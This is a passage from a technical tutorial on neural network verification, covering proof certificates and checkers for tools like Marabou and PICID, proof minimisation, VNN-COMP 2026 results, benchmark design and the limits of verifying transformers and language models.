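Everything on the left cancels, which leaves 0 ≤ −1. If the negated property is y ≤ −t instead, the same multipliers give 0 ≤ 4 − t, so this one certificate proves y > −t for every t above 4. At t = 4 the sum is 0 ≤ 0, which is true, and no other multipliers could produce a contradiction because the network does reach −4.

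A checker has to confirm four things:

1. No inequality has a negative multiplier. (An equation's multiplier may have either sign.)
2. The coefficients of each variable add up to zero.
3. The right-hand sides add up to a negative number.
4. Each constraint in the sum follows from the original problem.

The first three are arithmetic. The fourth is also easy for the last two rows of the table, which come from substituting the network's equations. The first two rows depend on the ReLUs and their bounds. If the ReLU for a is off, then a = 0 and the first constraint reduces to â ≥ −4. If it is on, then a = â and the constraint reduces to â ≤ 4. So the checker also needs proofs that â lies between −4 and 4, which are themselves small certificates. For example, x₁ ≤ 2, x₂ ≤ 2 and â − x₁ − x₂ = 0, each with multiplier 1, add up to â ≤ 4.

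Without the fourth check, a checker would accept a false proof. Suppose a bug in the verifier puts â and b̂ between −3 and 3. The upper lines become a − ½â ≤ 1.5 and b − ½b̂ ≤ 1.5, and for the negated property y ≤ −3.5 the same multipliers give 0 ≤ −0.5. The arithmetic is correct, but the claim y > −3.5 is false. No proof of â ≤ 3 exists, so a checker that requires one will catch the error.

### Proof trees

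One certificate is enough for the running example because the triangle relaxation is exact there. Usually the verifier has to split the problem into cases, and each case needs its own certificate. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added this kind of proof production to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. The proof is a tree with the same shape as the search, where each internal node is a case split and each leaf contains the multipliers that refute its case.

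Marabou writes every linear constraint as an equation and gives each variable a lower and an upper bound, so a certificate needs multipliers only for the equations. The checker uses these multipliers to add up the equations and works out how large the result can be within the bounds. In one leaf of an example by Isac and colleagues, a neuron's weighted sum s must be at least 0 because its ReLU is on. The equations add up to s = −2x₁ + 2x₂, with x₁ at least 2 and x₂ at most 1. So s is at most −2, and the leaf is UNSAT.

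The running example also has a proof of this kind, which doesn't use the triangle relaxation and splits on the ReLU for a:

| Node | Facts available | Bounds derived from a ReLU | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | the original constraints | a ≤ 4 and b ≤ 4 | none yet |
| Leaf: a is off | a = 0, â ≤ 0 | none needed | a ≤ 0, b ≤ 4 and −a − b ≤ −5 give 0 ≤ −1 |
| Leaf: a is on | a = â, â ≥ 0 | b ≤ 0 | a ≤ 4, b ≤ 0 and −a − b ≤ −5 give 0 ≤ −1 |

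Each bound in the third column is a lemma, and its proof has two parts. For b ≤ 0, the first part is a set of multipliers with which â + b̂ = 0 and −â ≤ 0 add up to b̂ ≤ 0. The second part is the rule that a ReLU neuron outputs 0 when its weighted sum is at most 0. Farkas' lemma can't prove this rule because a ReLU isn't linear, so the checker needs a list of such rules. Without the lemma b ≤ 0, the verifier would have had to split on the second ReLU too.

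The checker must also ensure that a proof uses each lemma only in cases where it holds. For example, the bound b ≤ 0 holds when a is on but can fail when a is off, since b = 4 at x₁ = x₂ = −2. Each lemma may cite only earlier lemmas, because otherwise two lemmas could justify each other.

On the ACAS Xu networks, Marabou produced proofs for almost all queries, and doing so slowed it by 5.7 per cent on average. Checking a proof usually took considerably less time than solving the query. But Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) point out in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that the proofs take up a lot of memory, and that verifiers have to switch off any optimisation the proof system doesn't support.

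### Who checks the checker

Marabou's first checker was part of Marabou. Cordeiro and colleagues note that it is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can introduce rounding errors of its own.

In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) wrote a replacement in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover. Imandra computes with exact numbers, and they proved the checker correct in the language they wrote it in. Komendantskaya calls it the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

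Exact arithmetic is slow, and *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), an earlier account of the project, describes several checking modes that trade reliability against speed. The bigger limitation is that the checker doesn't support basic optimisations that verifiers use. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) write in *PICID* that this restricts it to small networks.

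PICID is a verifier that combines Marabou with CaDiCaL, a Boolean satisfiability solver. CaDiCaL chooses which ReLUs are on or off, and Marabou does the arithmetic. When a case fails, PICID identifies the bounds the certificate used and puts only the decisions behind those bounds into the learned clause, so each clause comes with a proof.

PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. Each step of an Alethe proof derives a clause from earlier ones by a named rule, and the last step derives a contradiction. Alethe requires a multiplier for every inequality in a certificate, including the bounds that Marabou leaves implicit, so PICID computes the missing ones in exact arithmetic. An independent program, Carcara, then checks the proof, also in exact arithmetic. No one has formally verified Carcara, but it is much smaller than PICID, and other tools can translate Alethe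 proofs for the theorem prover Isabelle.

NeuralSAT, the clause-learning verifier by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, produces compact proofs that leave out many details, which its checker must fill in by repeatedly calling a mixed-integer solver. The solver uses floating-point arithmetic, and Isac and colleagues argue that this exposes the checker to the same reliability problems as NeuralSAT.

| System | Proof format | Checker | Checker's arithmetic |
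|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | its own | part of Marabou, in C++ | floating point |
| Imandra checker | Marabou's | formally proved correct | exact |
| PICID | Alethe | Carcara, independent but not formally proved | exact |
| NeuralSAT | its own | NeuralSAT's, with a mixed-integer solver | floating point |

### How many answers come with a valid proof

Isac and colleagues compared these verifiers on 180 ACAS Xu queries, with a 90-minute limit per query. They left out the Imandra checker because the version of Marabou that works with it is much slower. The times are averages in seconds over UNSAT queries.

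| Verifier | UNSAT answers | Valid proofs | Incomplete proofs | Checker ran out of time or memory | No proof | Time to verify | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, writing Alethe | 82 | 82 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 522 | 395 |
| PICID | 95 | 94 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 631 | 503 |
| PICID, 16 cores | 110 | 98 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 618 | 1,014 |
| NeuralSAT | 135 | 58 | 0 | 22 | 55 | 76 | 2,816 |

NeuralSAT proved the most properties and was by far the fastest, but fewer than half of its UNSAT answers had a valid proof. "Valid" here means that NeuralSAT's own floating-point checker accepted the proof. Checking also took far longer than solving. The averages in the last two columns cover different sets of queries. On the queries that all the methods solved, checking took 114 seconds for PICID and 731 for NeuralSAT.

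Writing proofs in Alethe also adds time. UNSAT queries took 1.18 to 1.6 times as long on average as with Marabou's own format, depending on the benchmark, but PICID's faster search more than made up for this. CVC5, a general SMT solver that can also produce Alethe proofs, solved none of the ACAS Xu queries within two hours.

Isac and colleagues report that more than 99 per cent of PICID's proofs were valid. Without parallel solving, PICID returned UNSAT on 558 queries across four benchmarks. It settled 54 of these while simplifying the query before the search, and produced no proof for them. Carcara fully accepted the proofs for 500 of the other 504, so about 90 per cent of all the UNSAT answers had a valid proof.

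The four failures are good evidence that checking works. Marabou tests each certificate before writing it down, and if the test fails, it leaves a "hole" in the Alethe proof, a step marked as unproven. Two of the four proofs had holes, including one from CERSYVE, a benchmark of networks meant to certify that a control system is safe. PICID had wrongly returned UNSAT on that query, and Marabou had found a counterexample. The hole showed which cases PICID may have got wrong. In the other two failures, Carcara found an invalid step, which means that the proof doesn't establish the property, though the property may still be true.

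Proving the verifier itself correct would remove the need to check individual answers. Komendantskaya considers this nearly infeasible for a mature verifier. Isac and colleagues say that Rocq-NN-Roll, a verifier with such a proof, handles networks of only a few neurons.

α,β-CROWN and similar tools owe much of their speed to linear bound propagation, which PICID leaves out because its results are harder to prove step by step. The organisers of VNN-COMP have named proofs for UNSAT answers as a longer-term goal. In the 2025 competition, a tool could get credit for an UNSAT answer without one, as long as no other tool produced a valid counterexample.

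### Making proofs smaller

Marabou records every lemma it derives during the search, whether or not the final proof needs it. On ACAS Xu, the average proof contained about 302,000 certificates, and 57 of the 180 queries ran out of memory. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) shrinks these proofs in two stages.

The first stage works backwards from each leaf. It finds the lemmas whose bounds the leaf's certificate uses, then the lemmas those depend on, and so on. Marabou can delete any lemma that this search never reaches.

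The second stage uses the slack in each certificate. In the leaf where a is off, the sum was 0 ≤ −1. Suppose a lemma had lowered b's upper bound from 4.5 to 4. Going back to 4.5 would change the sum to 0 ≤ −0.5, still a contradiction, so the leaf doesn't need the lemma. When a certificate uses several lemmas, the slack may not be enough to drop them all. If the slack is 1 and two lemmas contribute 0.5 and 0.6, only one can be dropped. The method drops the lemmas with the smallest contributions first, but keeps any that another part of the proof needs, since dropping those would save nothing.

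| ACAS Xu | Certificates per proof | Seconds to check | Seconds to verify | UNSAT answers | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 302,021 | 66.4 | 266 | 82 | 57 |
| First stage only | 59,231 | 8.7 | 300 | 107 | 0 |
| Both stages | 52,890 | 7.8 | 295 | 104 | 11 |

The first three columns of figures are averages over queries that every version solved. Most of the gain came from the first stage, and adding the second slightly reduced the number of UNSAT answers. A variant of the second stage preferentially drops lemmas that depend on many others. Across six benchmarks, this variant made proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller and reduced checking time by 30 to 88 per cent. Isac and colleagues report that it added 7 to 20 per cent to running time. The smallest gains were on a wine classifier with several types of activation function, where minimisation slightly reduced the number of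 queries solved within the limits.

Elboher and colleagues propose shrinking the network before proving anything about it. Their proof shows first that the property holds for a smaller network, and second that the smaller network's possible outputs include all those of the original. In the running example, one could replace the second ReLU with its interval, [0, 4]. The smaller network then computes y = −a − r, where r can be any number from 0 to 4. Showing that b always lies in that interval is enough to prove the second part.

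This smaller network has outputs as low as −8, so it is enough to prove y > −9 but not y > −5. When a proof fails for this reason, the method restores some of the detail and tries again. To avoid wasted work, it produces a proof only after an ordinary verifier returns UNSAT on the smaller network. Elboher and colleagues describe a design that combines Marabou with the verifier CORA but leave its evaluation to later work, so it isn't yet clear how much smaller the proofs would be.

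### What a valid proof leaves open

A certificate proves that a list of constraints has no solution, but not that the list describes the right question. Suppose a user again enters the false claim y > 1 without negating it. The constraints then require a + b ≤ −1, and adding −a ≤ 0 and −b ≤ 0 gives 0 ≤ −1. This certificate is correct, so every checker will accept it even though the claim is false.

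PICID's proofs also don't cover the translation from the network file to the constraints. They begin with a list of equations and bounds, which Carcara can't compare with the ONNX file. PICID inherits from Marabou a step that simplifies the query before the search starts. The proofs don't cover this step either, so a bug in it could lead to a valid proof about the wrong network.

Proving the translation correct would require an exact definition of what an ONNX file means, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that none exists. The documentation for convolution, a basic operation in image networks, describes it in a single sentence that doesn't define the calculation. Converting a network to ONNX is also largely manual and unverified. For now, the best safeguard is the earlier test with recorded inputs.

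An exact checker removes the solver's rounding errors but not those of the deployed network. Isac and colleagues say that verifiers still assume an ideal mathematical version of the network. The certificate can help because it shows a margin by which the property holds. In the running example, the sum 0 ≤ −1 has a slack of 1 and the negated property has multiplier 1, so the certificate proves a margin of 1, which is ample for 32-bit rounding. With a slack of 0.0000001, the proof would still be valid for the ideal network, but it wouldn't show whether the deployed one is safe.

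## Choosing a solver and judging what is within reach

PICID produces proofs that an independent program can check, but it lacks the fast bound propagation behind α,β-CROWN's results. Other solvers have similar trade-offs, so the right choice depends on the network, the input region and how the answer will be used.

### What to find out about the problem

The number of inputs that vary over the region usually matters most. Earlier results showed that splitting the inputs works well when only a handful vary, while splitting the ReLUs works better when hundreds or thousands of inputs vary.

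Writing the problem differently can sometimes change the number of inputs. MetaRoom, a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe in their report on VNN-COMP 2026, tests whether an image classifier keeps its label when a robot's camera moves slightly. A single number describes the movement, but the benchmark gives each pixel its own bounds, so the solver has to handle 5,376 inputs. These bounds also allow images that no camera movement would produce. In the cGAN benchmark, an image generator turns a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings into a picture of the road ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. Solvers treat the two as one network with only five inputs, although the largest version has 68 million parameters. However, a proof covers only pictures the generator can produce.

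Counting the unstable ReLUs also helps, and takes one pass of bound propagation. If there are none, the network is linear over the region and verifying it needs no search. This happens in the running example if both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1 instead of between −2 and 2. Then â lies between 1 and 2 and b̂ between −2 and −1, so y = −x₁ − x₂ throughout the region. With 20 unstable ReLUs, there are at most 2²⁰ (about a million) on/off combinations, and a mixed-integer solver can usually rule out most of them quickly. With thousands, it is better to compute looser bounds on a graphics processor and examine many more cases.

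More solvers support ReLU networks than any other kind. Networks with smooth activations such as the sigmoid need a tool that can bound those functions, such as α,β-CROWN or PyRAT. Networks with sign activations are even harder to verify. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of 45 properties of traffic-sign classifiers with sign activations, but no tool in the 2026 competition proved any of the other nine.

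If the property is probably false, an attack or an optimiser is enough, because any counterexample it finds is easy to check. If the property is probably true, the solver has to be sound, and if other people will rely on the answer, a proof-producing solver such as Marabou or PICID may be worth the extra time. A user who needs the exact margin can minimise the output with a mixed-integer solver, but bound propagation is enough for a guaranteed lower bound on the margin.

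The choice is narrower still for properties that compare two runs of a network, such as monotonicity. In 2026, only five of the 13 tools solved any of the monotonicity problems on the ACAS Xu networks. Licences also affect the choice. CORA and NNV need MATLAB, NeuralSAT needs Gurobi, and PyRAT is closed source but free for academic research.

### Attack first, then bound, then search

It makes sense to try the cheapest methods first:

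1. Attack the network. If the attack finds a counterexample, confirm it on the deployed network and stop.
2. Compute bounds without splitting, first with fixed slopes and then with optimised ones. If the bounds prove the property, stop.
3. Run a complete search, with a time limit chosen in advance.

SuperSimple, a 2026 entry, uses only the first two steps, so its results show how much they can do without the third. On the 3,373 problems in the competition's regular track, it found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 per cent as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27 per cent as many. Attacks therefore find most of the counterexamples that any current tool can find, and search is mainly useful for proving properties. The shortcut also has risks, since SuperSimple gave 14 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect, all on SAT ReLU.

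Search helps much more on some benchmarks than on others. SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 problems about malware classifiers, so a complete search could have solved at most one more. On 200 problems from CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, SuperSimple found 33 counterexamples and no proofs, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties.

Raising the time limit may not help much. If a search has split every open case to the same depth, one more level doubles the number of cases, so doubling the time limit may gain only one more split per case. It is then often better to shrink the input region, divide it into parts and report on each, or retrain the network.

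### How to report an "unknown"

An "unknown" is neither a weak proof nor a sign of a fault. To make it useful, a report should include:

- the network, the input region and the property
- the solver's version and settings, the hardware and the time limit
- the reason the solver stopped
- the best lower bound it proved and the lowest output anyone found

In the running example, suppose the property is y > −4.1. A search that stops early has proved that y is at least −4.3, and an attack has found an input where y is −3.9. The property is undecided, but we can still report that the minimum of y lies between −4.3 and −3.9. If a requirement of y > −4.5 would also be acceptable, the search has proved it.

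When a solver stops without an answer, what to try next depends on why it stopped. A complete solver that ran out of time might finish with a longer limit, but an incomplete method that ran to the end will return "unknown" again however long the limit. A solver can also return "unknown" for reasons unrelated to the property. SobolBox, for example, does so for any network with more than 21,201 inputs.

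When a report covers many queries, timeouts can change which network looks better. For the benchmark Challenging Certified Training, α,β-CROWN ran on 10,000 test images for each of six classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows two of the classifiers, with each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image allowed to change by up to 2/255.

| Classifier | Correct label | Correct and proved robust | Timed out | Possible share robust |
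|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04 to 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28 to 74.61% |

If the timeouts count as failures, the narrower network is ahead by almost six percentage points. Leaving them out of the total makes the two nearly equal, at 70.7 and 70.4 per cent. If all the timed-out cases are in fact robust, the wider network is ahead. An honest report gives all three counts (proved, disproved and unknown) without ranking the networks.

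### Results from VNN-COMP

The organisers of VNN-COMP run each tool on cloud machines of equal cost, with a time limit for every problem. A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and a timeout or an "unknown" scores nothing. There is no bonus for speed. The organisers rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, then add up each tool's benchmark scores to get its final score.

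In July 2026, 13 tools competed on 24 benchmarks in the regular track, which consists of the benchmarks that at least half the participants voted for. The extended track had another six benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025, seven tools competed on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. The table gives results for the regular track. Its 2025 figures come from the strict count, which allowed no tolerance for counterexamples.

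| Tool | Score 2026 (maximum 2,400) | Solved 2026 (of 3,373) | Score 2025 (maximum 1,600) | Solved 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,566.9 | 2,575 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | did not enter | |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,228.4 | 2,092 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,430.2 | 2,437 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 796.4 | 1,101 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 987.2 | 1,872 |

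α,β-CROWN also won the extended track in 2026, with the full 600 points, ahead of Vibecheck with 574 and PyRAT with 478. The two years' totals aren't comparable because the benchmarks changed.

The penalty for an incorrect answer cancels the points from 15 correct ones and can change the rankings. On the safeNLP benchmark, NeuralSAT solved 963 of 1,080 problems, but the organisers counted 86 other answers as incorrect. That gave 9,630 − 12,900 = −3,270 points, which became a score of zero. Without those penalties, NeuralSAT would have finished just ahead of PyRAT. A guess still gains points on average if it is right more than 93.75 per cent of the time, and a wrong UNSAT loses points only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

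The 2026 rules also changed how near misses are scored. If a counterexample's output falls short of violating the property by up to 0.0001, the tool that found it now earns points, but the organisers no longer use the counterexample to mark another tool's UNSAT result as incorrect.

Every benchmark has the same weight in the final score, whatever its size, so each of the 12 problems in cersyve is worth 8.3 points and each problem in safeNLP is worth 0.09. A user should therefore look at the results on the benchmark most like their own problem before the overall ranking. The tool nnenum, for example, came eleventh in 2026 but solved every problem in two benchmarks, one on predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts and one on steering a taxiing aircraft.

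### Why the leading tools have converged

Ladner and colleagues conclude, as the organisers did in 2025, that the best tools use linear bound propagation on graphics processors within a branch-and-bound search. Splitting compensates for the loose bounds, and the graphics processor processes the many resulting cases. The approach also extends to new kinds of network, because a developer only has to supply valid linear upper and lower bounds for each new operation.

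Vibecheck is further evidence that this approach works. It combines bound propagation and optimised slopes with a mixed-integer solver and a branching search on a graphics processor. Its developers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding tool, Claude Code, write it over two months. It came second and gave no answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the code is sound.

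The winner, α,β-CROWN, lost points on only three of the 24 regular benchmarks, all proposed by its own developers. They had proposed at least seven in total, but the results don't support the suspicion that this shaped the contest, since the tool got the full 100 points on each of the other 17. A more practical concern is that participants tune their tools' settings for the competition, so a newcomer may not get the same results with the defaults. NeuralSAT's developers say that their tool needs no tuning.

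### Why the number of parameters misleads

The 2026 results show that a network's number of parameters (its weights and biases) is a poor guide to whether a solver can verify it. People often rely on this number anyway.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
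| Small vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 70 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 | 110 |
| TLLVerifyBench | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 18 | 15 |

VGG16 is the largest network here, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its problems. Some allow only one pixel to change, while others allow all 150,528 input values to change. When one pixel changes, most neurons in the early layers keep the same value, so few of their ReLUs are unstable. The problems also had generous time limits, averaging 20 minutes each.

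LSNC-ReLU has only 275 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck were the only solvers to prove any of its properties. Each query tests the stability of a quadrotor controller over a ring of states instead of the neighbourhood of a single state, which probably explains why the initial bounds are so loose.

The vision transformers are also difficult because they use a step called attention, which multiplies together numbers that both depend on the input. Bounds on such products are often loose. For example, if u and v are always equal and lie between −1 and 1, their product is never negative, but interval arithmetic puts it between −1 and 1. Attention also uses exponentials, so splitting ReLUs can't make the network linear.

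On this benchmark, ACT returned UNSAT on all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No other tool found a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had removed images on which a strong attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten answers that the organisers counted as incorrect. Until someone independently confirms ACT's proofs, 123 is the safer estimate of how many of these problems current tools can prove.

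### Training networks that are easier to verify

Two networks can compute the same function and differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Li and Nguyen's tool ReluSplitter makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it so that more of its ReLUs are unstable but its outputs stay the same. On a set of 120 problems that mixed original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved all of them, NeuralSAT solved 108 and PyRAT solved 94.

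Training can make a network easier to verify. One method computes interval bounds on the network's outputs during training and penalises the network when those bounds allow a wrong label. In the earlier example of two identical neurons, y is always 0, but interval arithmetic puts it between −4 and 4. A penalty on the width of those bounds would push the weights towards zero. The output would still be 0, and the bounds would be narrow enough to verify this.

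This method may lower accuracy, because weights that keep the bounds tight may not fit the data as well. The classifiers in Challenging Certified Training were trained with MTL-IBP, which combines the interval penalty with training on attacked images. The standard-width CIFAR-10 network trained for pixel changes of up to 2/255 labels 83.54 per cent of images correctly, and 6.58 per cent of its queries time out. The network trained for changes of up to 8/255 has only 1.34 per cent timeouts, but its accuracy is 57.19 per cent. For a safety-critical system, the loss of accuracy may matter more than the extra proofs.

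Even this kind of training doesn't remove the need for search. Across all six classifiers, about 5 per cent of queries (2,994 of 60,000) timed out. Someone who plans to verify a network should therefore try the verifier on early versions of it, while they can still change the width or the training method.

### How benchmark designers choose the problems

The percentage of problems a tool solves in the competition doesn't estimate how often it will succeed on ordinary problems. For Challenging Certified Training, for example, the designer grouped the 60,000 queries by running time and drew 30 per cent of the benchmark problems from those that had timed out, although timeouts made up only 5 per cent of the original queries. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 problems, or 63 per cent, compared with 95 per cent of the original set.

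Other designers removed easy cases. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they left out every image that the basic version of CROWN could verify, which helps explain why SuperSimple proved nothing on either. They kept some problems with known counterexamples, about 18 per cent in CIFAR-100, to expose false proofs. For the vision transformers, they removed both the easy proofs and the images that an attack could defeat. Removing easy cases is sensible when comparing tools that already solve them, but it makes the tools look weaker than they are in everyday use.

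The choice of networks has the opposite effect. The vision transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. The YOLO object-detection benchmark replaces most of the original network with a much smaller one. NN4Sys uses a single network in place of a tree of networks that solvers could not handle. So the benchmarks combine unusually hard queries with unusually simple networks, and we can't infer the size of one bias from the other.

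### Sentences and boxes: safeNLP

For most of these benchmarks, the main obstacle is the computation that solving requires. In language, people also often cannot write the property they care about as constraints. SafeNLP has only this second problem, since solvers handle it easily but their results leave open whether the model has that property.

One of its two datasets concerns whether a chatbot can recognise that a user is asking if it is human, and the other concerns medical questions that could lead to harmful advice. Its designers made the properties in four steps:

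1. Take a sentence that the classifier should recognise.
2. Produce variants with the same meaning, by changing characters and words and by having a language model, Vicuna, rephrase the sentence.
3. Convert each variant into a list of 30 numbers, called an embedding, using a separate language model, Sentence-BERT.
4. Find the smallest box that contains all these embeddings, and require the classifier to give every point in the box the right label.

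The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 1,080 problems within the limit of 20 seconds per problem, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662.

These answers don't cover every way to phrase a question. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and two variants of a sentence landed at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The box around them is a square that also contains (0, 1), which may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample there may be harmless. A third variant that nobody generated might land at (1.2, 0.5), outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. With 30 numbers, the box has about a billion corners, and the variants can lie at very few of them. The verified network also starts after the embedding, so the proof doesn't cover errors in Sentence-BERT.

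A faster solver would not fix any of this. The designers could use a smaller or differently shaped region, but they would still need a reason to believe that it contains every sentence with the same meaning.

### Transformers and language models

Researchers have begun to apply related methods to small, real language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers BERT-tiny, with 4.4 million parameters, and GPT-2, with 124 million. The GPT-2 test concerns which token (a word or part of a word) the model predicts next when the numbers inside it change slightly. Directly calculating how the output scores for all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary respond to such a change required too much computation.

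The certificates include a safety factor and are checked with random sampling and attacks. With a factor of 2, these checks found no false certificates in 450 cases (150 samples at three sizes of change). But raising the factor to 2 reduced the share certified at a change of 0.002 from 54 to 40 per cent. A factor based on sampling makes a certificate more trustworthy, but the certificate is still not a proof, because the samples may have missed a counterexample. Other work, including *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), aims to analyse transformers more tightly.

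Whether constraint methods can support safety claims about large models depends partly on what the claims cover, and there are reasons for optimism about narrow ones. Size alone is not a barrier, since solvers settled every query about VGG16, which has more parameters than GPT-2. The first attempts on ACAS Xu took up to several days per problem, and α,β-CROWN now proves many of the same properties in about two seconds. A useful claim also need not cover the whole model. SafeNLP's designers suggest screening a larger system's inputs with a small verified classifier, and solvers can easily handle a network of 4,000 parameters.

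The first argument against trying to verify current language models is the amount of computation it would take. The best confirmed result on vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters leaves 77 of 200 problems unresolved, even for pixel changes of 1/255. Current language models are much larger than these transformers or GPT-2. They also run once for every token they write, and each token becomes part of the next input, so a verifier would have to track the effects of a change through all those runs.

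The more serious objection is that some important properties have no formal specification. One example is the claim that a model will never help someone build a weapon. Its input region is every possible request, and a prompt of 100 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary can take about 10⁴⁷⁰ forms. Its output set is every harmless reply, and whether a reply is harmless depends on its meaning and on what the reader already knows. No one has a set of constraints that captures this, so even a solver with unlimited speed could not verify the claim. Proving an easier property, such as a stable next token, would not establish it either. A verified filter has the same gap on a smaller scale, because its proof covers only the boxes someone specified and leaves the model behind the filter unverified.

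The talk *Provably Safe AI* proposes a way around both obstacles. It argues against assuming that people will deploy powerful networks directly, and describes work on AI tools that write programs together with proofs of correctness. The reported success rates were 27 per cent in Lean, 44 per cent in Rust and 82 per cent in Dafny. Such programs have a precise meaning, and a proof about one holds even if the network that wrote the program is unreliable. But this only helps with tasks that an ordinary program can do, and someone still has to state correctly what the program should do.
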